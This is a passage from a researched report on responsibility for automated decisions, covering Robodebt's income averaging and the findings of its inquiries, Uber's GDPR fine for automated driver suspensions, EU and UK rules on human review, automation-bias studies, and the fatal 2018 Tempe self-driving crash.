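| Supposed overpayment | None | A$400 |

The bill is 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty, for benefits that the department had paid correctly.

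The table also implies that the department underpaid this person by A$200 in each of the first 13 fortnights. But the steps listed in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) identify only fortnights in which the average exceeds the declared income, so nobody would have noticed. Even if the department had subtracted the underpayments, it would still have demanded A$2,600. A benefit can't fall below zero, so in this example earnings above A$1,400 a fortnight don't reduce it any further while the person is working. Averaging moves some of those earnings into the fortnights without work, where they do reduce the benefit.

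Income averaging causes no error for somebody who earns the same amount all year, and the largest errors for people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, gives students as an example in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from those that staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that is nearly always wrong needs someone to check its results, and the scheme was meant to save money by removing the staff who did so.

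### Moving the burden of proof

Robodebt required recipients to prove that they didn't owe a debt, whereas officials had previously had to establish that one existed. Recipients had to account for periods going back as long as five years, although Human Services' website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some had trouble getting records because their employers had closed or they were on bad terms with them. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to reply online.

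About 60 per cent of the 2,600 people in the 2015 pilots never replied. Officials went on defending averaging as a "last resort" for people who gave no information, even though it becomes the normal procedure when most people don't answer. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them had replied and correctly confirmed how much they earned in the year, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average that figure.

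Averaging could be lawful when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income, and officials had sometimes used it that way before Robodebt. A recipient's silence, however, did not show whether they had earned the same amount every fortnight. In late 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

That settled the case without the civil proportionality test, but the scheme would have done badly on it. Recovering real overpayments is a legitimate aim, but a calculation that produces false debts is a poor way to pursue it, and the department already had a milder and more accurate method, asking the employer. The best defence is that checking 866,857 mismatches at the old rate would have taken 43 years. But a mismatch isn't a debt, and the Royal Commission thought that the files already reviewed had probably yielded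 most of the money. The scheme also made people reconstruct their past pay, often years after they had spent the benefits, when the department could have legally required employers to provide the information but didn't.

### The bill

The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In 2020 it promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion. The first class action was settled for A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs. The settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money.

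The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million for the harm the scheme caused, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment would be about A$3,800. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

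The New Daily also gives a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The two settlements and the A$1.751 billion add up to almost exactly that:

1,751 + 112 + 475 + 13.5 + 60 = A$2,411.5 million

The A$1.751 billion therefore probably includes the A$746 million in refunds. These sums don't measure the worst harm. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money, and by July 2017 the responsible minister knew that two families blamed the scheme.

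### Who knew, who signed and who kept silent

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind those benefits. The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch in 2014. Officials there, who were not lawyers, misread a section of the Social Security Act as already allowing averaging. Late that year, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation.

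According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge, forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD", then removed the references to averaging and to new legislation from a draft brief for ministers. The final brief mentioned that legislation would be needed, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments would work on the necessary changes to the law.

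By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said it needed no legislation. It did not mention averaging, and it promised no change to how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal no longer raised a legal problem. It found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the document was misleading and said nothing. Campbell called this an oversight. The human services minister, Marise Payne, was entitled to rely on the assurance.

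The scheme might have ended in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many incorrect debts. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to Campbell with her concerns. The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice while Campbell was away, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped when she returned. Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, knew that the legal arguments were weak but didn't recommend an outside opinion because the executives didn't want one. Christian Porter, by then the social services minister, should have asked for whatever legal advice his department held. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, improved the letters and the website but didn't change the use of averaging. He also used information about individual recipients to discourage criticism in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of power.

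The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry at the same time. Social Services first supplied a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which defended averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns it raised. Officials had deceived the Ombudsman's office, but the office had both opinions and chose not to question the legality of averaging. In April 2017 it reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers quoted that report for the next two years.

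Other checks failed less publicly. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set aside several debts because an average could not prove income. Their rulings were not public, so Human Services could correct each case and keep averaging for everyone else. In August 2018, a law firm's draft opinion also rejected averaging, but officials left it as a draft. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes a finding that Stuart Robert, a later minister, defended the debts with figures he "knew could not be right". The government stopped only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, rejected averaging in September 2019, with a court case approaching.

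### Many hands

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that none seems responsible for the result. Almost everyone in this account could point to somebody else. The compliance staff could say they weren't lawyers, the lawyers could say they had given their advice, and the ministers could say the Cabinet papers had reassured them.

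The Robodebt software divided people's income by the number of fortnights, as its designers intended, and anyone could have checked the result on paper. Because the software did nothing unpredictable, the case isn't a responsibility gap of the kind that Matthias described. Several people knew enough to deserve part of the blame, but no one had to answer for the scheme as a whole.

The Royal Commission tried to determine who was to blame. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, far more than the judges in the SyRI case saw. Its report names people, dates and drafts, providing an explanation that compensation alone doesn't. But the Commission could not punish anyone, and it existed only because the new government elected in 2022 wanted one. It sent six names to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which the public could not read for almost two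 and a half years, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. Its reasons, as reported in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, were that the Royal Commission had already explored the matter fully and that it could not impose sanctions itself. Its own inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025. The results differ a good deal from the Royal Commission's:

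| | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet | Corrupt conduct: misled officials at Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy head of Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Dishonestly failed to give proper legal advice | No corrupt conduct |
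| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, and hid the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

The findings differ partly because the later investigation asked only whether these six people had been corrupt in particular episodes, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. But it also disagreed about facts. It was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no legislation was necessary. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the findings clear him of misleading Cabinet and support his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Averaging was longstanding, but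 the earlier practice usually involved the recipient's agreement or other evidence.

Nobody will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains that Withnell and Wilson made their most damaging admissions in its own hearings, where the law compels witnesses to answer but bars prosecutors from using the answers against them. Without those admissions, a jury would have had reasonable doubt. An inquiry that can compel answers can establish what happened more fully than a trial could, but the evidence it gets this way can't be used to convict. The hearings were also private, so the public has to judge the Commission's decision to clear four people from the written report.

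The public service's own process reached more people. The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports that 12 of the 16 officials breached the code of conduct, 97 times between them. They include Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, although Leon had raised doubts about the scheme's legality in 2018. Campbell's employer had already suspended her without pay from a senior post on the AUKUS defence pact in July 2023, according to The Northern Daily Leader. The Royal Commission had asked for the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials, which suggests that the existing rules could do little to people who had left.

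### The signature nobody had to give

No single named person ever had to certify that the calculation was lawful. As with the note about the school in Minab, the crucial information existed but was in the wrong department. Social Services had the legal advice but didn't run the software, while Human Services ran the software and treated the advice as an obstacle. The Cabinet paperwork included a statement about legislation, but its wording was so loose that it could have referred only to permission to spend the money.

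Three of the Royal Commission's recommendations address this. It recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, and that any legal advice on that point go with the proposal to other departments and ministers. It also recommended that the proposal record whether the Australian Government Solicitor, who works outside both departments, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own, and reports that the government has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman.

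These rules would probably have stopped Robodebt in its 2014 form, when the papers still mentioned averaging. They would have been weaker once the proposal no longer mentioned it, because a lawyer reading that proposal could honestly certify it. To be effective, the certificate would have to cover the formula in the software and a few worked cases, including someone who works for half the year, and somebody would have to renew it whenever the formula changed. The person signing would also need some independence, since the Royal Commission found that pressure had influenced the 2017 opinion.

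### Reform of automated decisions

Progress on the software itself has been slower. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias.

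Public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025, but the government had not published a draft by November 2026, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026, and the House of Representatives is still considering it. The bill would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision about them, explain the basis for the decision, and guarantee a right to review.

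Those duties would have helped Robodebt's recipients, who couldn't tell from their notices how the department had calculated the debt. But review alone didn't stop the scheme, because Human Services carried on after losing cases at the tribunal. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, wants more than the bill is reported to contain: compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems, and an independent regulator that can investigate them. Its November 2026 report, *Computer Says No*, supports this with a current example, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The centre says that the tool often underestimates their needs and that assessors aren't allowed to correct it.

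## Uber's fine and European rules on who made a decision

Australia's parliament is still considering a law that would make agencies tell people when software has made a decision about them. The European Union has had such a law since 2018, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), used it to fine the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers with no human involvement. Many other automated systems involve a person near the end of the process, and for these it is harder to determine how much that person must do before the decision counts as theirs.

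### Why the software suspended drivers

Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. Paganini (2026), in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, quotes the AP's statement that from 2018 to 2022 the software could deactivate an account for either of two reasons:

- Suspected fraud led to a temporary deactivation. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples: the software concluded that a driver had made an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or had accepted a trip without meaning to complete it.
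- Low customer ratings also led to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the violation to the "complete absence of human intervention". The software might not distinguish a driver who detoured around a closed road from one who was cheating, but a person could have asked why the driver took the longer route. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation, which made it harder for them to object.

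Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The AP says that computers sometimes did permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings. Which account is right affects how serious the violation was, but even a short suspension can cost a driver a week's rent, and its brevity doesn't show who decided to impose it. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber ended the automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

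### How the AP set the fine

European law caps such fines at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) gives Uber's turnover for 2025 as about €44.5 billion, so:

- Maximum: 0.04 × €44.5 billion = €1.78 billion
- Actual fine: €0.825 billion ÷ €44.5 billion ≈ 1.85 per cent of turnover

Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, which sounds absurd, but that count covers only one of the five years and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP hasn't published its own count of the drivers affected, so outsiders can't properly judge Uber's objection. The law also ties fines to turnover to deter large companies, and a fine based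 only on the drivers' lost fares might have cost Uber less than hiring reviewers.

Uber has appealed, and is still contesting the AP's fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, which came from the same French complaint. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the regulation. Uber may therefore end up paying much less, and the final amount may take years to settle. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), regulators and courts will probably look to the appeal for guidance on the line between flagging a case for a person and deciding it.

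The drivers get nothing from the fine. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of 171 of them in 2020. Six years later, PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### What Article 22 forbids

According to the AP, Uber broke Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, breaks this into three conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation lists automatic refusal of online credit as one example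 of a similar effect, and losing access to paid work seems at least as serious.

A company or public body may still let a computer decide alone in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable protections.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

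The contract exception looks like the most natural one for Uber, since drivers work under a contract. However, the decision has to be necessary, not merely convenient. Uber's current policies include human review and it still runs its business, so it is hard to argue that it couldn't have had reviewers in 2019. A narrower system might be easier to defend. For example, the software could withhold payment for one suspicious trip until a person had reviewed it, while letting the driver accept other trips. That would be the milder measure required at the third step of the civil proportionality test.

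Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people must invoke. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a ban in 2017 guidelines. This matters because people rarely invoke rights they haven't heard of. In an AP survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for a human. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under that text, a company could decide by computer alone even if a person could have made the decision.

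### When the score is the decision

An obvious way to get round the word "solely" in the ban is to have an employee click "approve" after the computer decides. The same 2017 guidelines require more than a token human review. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

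A lender had refused credit to a person identified in the judgment as OQ, because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA gave the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The German data protection authority refused to intervene, and the case went to court.

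On the narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA only calculated a probability and the bank made the decision. That would have left OQ unable to get an explanation from either, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that the decision was the bank's. The judges saw a risk that this reading would let companies circumvent the law. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

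Under the ruling, what the last person in the chain does with the score matters more than their job title. Suppose two banks use the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who fall below the cut-off, while the other checks their payslips and refuses 60. A loan officer signs each letter at both banks, but the first bank clearly draws strongly on the score. The CJEU gave no percentage, so cases between these two remain open. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a very accurate score would also produce it. A court would have to ask what the loan officer looked at and whether the officer would have noticed a mistake.

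The GDPR doesn't apply in Gaza, but by the same reasoning, a Lavender listing would count as the decision in any unit that treated it as confirmation.

A second CJEU ruling, in February 2025, dealt with secrecy. Rijo explains that companies must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person. If they claim a trade secret, they must submit it to the authority or court to weigh, rather than refuse to answer. That rule would have made it harder for the Dutch state to keep SyRI's risk model from the judges.

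### Britain allows what the EU forbids

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A computer may now make most serious decisions alone, though restrictions remain for sensitive data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C of the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, get a human to intervene, and contest it.

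In practice, EU and British law differ mostly in when a person reviews a driver's case. Under EU law, unless an exception applies, the review must happen before the account closes. In Britain the software can close the account, and the driver then has to ask for a person to review the decision. That may be enough for a driver who knows the rules and can live without income for a few days. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that Uber's old process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain either, because the British safeguards include telling people about automated decisions.

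Article 22C gives people a right to information and a human review only if the decision was made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that Article 22D lets a minister define. Someone rejected by an official on a computer's advice doesn't have those particular rights, so organisations have a reason to describe their reviewers as meaningfully involved.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule can fill part of this gap for public authorities. In the Tameside case of 1976, an education minister had ordered a local council to carry out a plan to abolish its grammar schools. The judges considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq would extend that duty to software. An official who relies heavily on a machine's recommendation should find out whether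 the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the law involved and how far the official relies on the machine.

This could have been useful in Robodebt. An official who asked how reliable the averages were would have found Human Services' own damning analysis and had no good reason to continue.

The duty has limits, however. British courts mainly let the authority decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes essential once an official depends on the system. That argument may work for an untested system, but a court might not fault an official who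 believed a vendor's optimistic test results. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help an Uber driver.

In September 2026, a committee of both houses of the British parliament reached a similar view of nominal reviewers. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee considered a "human in the loop" insufficient if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the result. The committee wanted a new AI law, partly because British law puts more of the burden on users of AI systems than on their designers. The government did not commit to one in its November reply, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

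### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

The EU has tried to put duties on designers and users alike. Its AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act lists many of these uses in an annex, Annex III, including hiring and managing workers, scoring credit, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. The main duties divide roughly like this:

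| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, test accuracy, write instructions that state the system's limits | Follow the instructions; public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
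| During use | Monitor performance and correct faults | Watch for problems, report serious ones, keep the logs |
| People affected | | Tell them that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them |

Under the AI Act, a city that buys a program to flag benefit fraud is a deployer, and the software company is the provider. Uber wrote its own software, so it would be both. Dividing the roles this way addresses the kind of misunderstanding that CENTCOM and Palantir seem to have had about Maven. A provider would have to state the system's limits in the instructions, and a deployer who ignored them would be in breach. The Act exempts military systems, though.

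National Law Review notes that the duties apply even if a person formally makes the final decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. The Act may not cover very simple software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A European version of Robodebt would probably not count as AI, because it would only have to divide annual income by 26, but it would still come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

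### How often reviewers catch mistakes

All these laws assume that a person who checks a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept incorrect output automation bias, and the AI Act, which uses the same term, requires reviewers to be aware of it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated breast scans on the standard scale for how suspicious they look, next to a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the other two:

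| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

For the inexperienced group, the calculation is:

(28 × 0.797 + 12 × 0.198) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.62

The made-up suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 scans (70 per cent). Only the most experienced radiologists did better than someone who copied every suggestion without looking, and they did only slightly better. The others lost accuracy by rejecting about a fifth of the correct suggestions while accepting most of the wrong ones.

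The test was harsh, because a real system that was wrong for three scans in ten might soon lose its users' trust. Radiologists also disagree with each other about that often, so some of the answers counted as errors were probably defensible. But the radiologists had years of training and could see the whole image, while an employee checking a fraud flag often lacks both that kind of training and the full evidence.

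*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from a child-abuse hotline in the United States, where software scored each call for risk and a fault had produced some wrong scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if going against it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

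AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who thinks rubber-stamping can be a sensible way for overloaded officials to get decent decisions without too much effort. The radiologists' results partly support this, since most of them would have scored higher by agreeing with everything. But if a reviewer does best by always agreeing, whoever chose the system and vouched for its accuracy should answer for the decision instead of the reviewer, much as Canada's directive names a responsible official for each system.

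### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who is supposed to catch mistakes needs time, information and the authority to refuse.

The easiest burden to calculate is reviewers' time. If a company's software flags 2,000 drivers a month and 5 per cent of the flags are wrong, 100 drivers are wrongly flagged. If reviewers caught these errors as rarely as the inexperienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions, about 80 innocent drivers would still lose their income each month. Reviewing all 2,000 cases would take 100 hours at three minutes each, or 500 hours at 15 minutes each, which is enough time to look at the route and call the driver. The longer reviews would require about three full-time employees, and a company with billions in revenue would struggle to argue that this was an unreasonable expense.

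A reviewer needs information other than the score. The hotline workers had the call itself, but an employee who sees just "fraud risk: high" can only agree with the score or guess. The reviewer should also know how often the system is wrong, and in which kinds of case. The reviews before the Minab strike failed because the reviewers lacked this information, not because they lacked authority.

A reviewer has authority if they can say no without needing an excuse. In draft guidance from March 2025, summarised by PPC Land, the AP argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the system and must use it when the case calls for it. A company can undermine that power without changing its written policy, for example by questioning employees about every flag they reject but never about the ones they approve. Australia's home care assessors cannot overrule the system, however much time they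 get. Drivers who supervise a partly automated car can take over whenever they like, but may have only seconds to do it.

Employers can test whether their reviewers catch errors by mixing in cases where they know the recommendation is wrong, as the mammography researchers did. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, projecting pictures of guns and knives onto X-rays of harmless bags and counting how many the screeners find.

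## Driving systems: crashes, fault and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two to prevent a fatal crash, while a person reviewing fraud flags has minutes to catch a mistake, and an appeal can often undo the harm. After two fatal crashes in the United States, prosecutors and a jury had to decide how to divide blame between the person in the driver's seat and the company behind the software, and they reached very different answers. Lawmakers in Britain and engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, have tried to settle the question before crashes happen.

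### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had built the car from a Volvo SUV, and a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel in case the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

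The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was already on the road, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the car was doing 44 mph. Even within the software's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
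| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the positions it had already recorded for her, so it couldn't calculate that she was crossing. By default it also didn't predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, although test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people doing so.

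The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the car didn't alert Vasquez until the pause was over. The software would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

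Hard braking at that point would probably not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it much less severe. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, its speed on reaching her would have been roughly:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph

It actually hit her at 39 mph. The calculation is generous, because Uber had also limited how abruptly the braking could increase. Somebody at Uber had in effect made a proportionality judgement, weighing many needless jolts against a few serious injuries. The worry about jolts was reasonable, since a car that brakes suddenly for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Braking gently after the one-second check had confirmed the danger is harder to defend. After the crash, Uber changed this rule and had the software keep an object's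 history when its classification changed. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

The NTSB also examined Uber, whose self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager. The division had put two people in each test car, but dropped the second in late 2017 so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the fatal trip.

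The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The legal consequences were much more one-sided. A prosecutor from another county took over the decision on Uber because the local office had worked with the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)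 quotes her lawyer's argument that, with only one employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when" a crash would happen. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone.

Because of the settlement, no jury considered Uber's share of the fault. US law bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a civil claim for damages, so at a trial the lawyers would have had to prove the same facts by other means.

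### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash and was published before prosecutors charged Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish developed the idea from the history of aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015) found in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* that attention stayed on human responsibility even as autopilots took over more of the flying. A long-standing US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld it.

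Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board:

1. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off because it needs those readings.
2. The aircraft went into a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A stall means that the wings no longer produce enough lift.
3. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down.
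4. The two pilots' controls weren't linked, so neither could feel that the other was steering in the opposite direction.
5. The nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot did the right thing and lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Air France Flight 447 hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after its sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots, but the French investigators also described problems with training and with the feedback from the controls. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted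 as having failed.

Elish doesn't think that planes would be safer with less automation, or that every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. Many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could tell that something was wrong only when patients reported pain.

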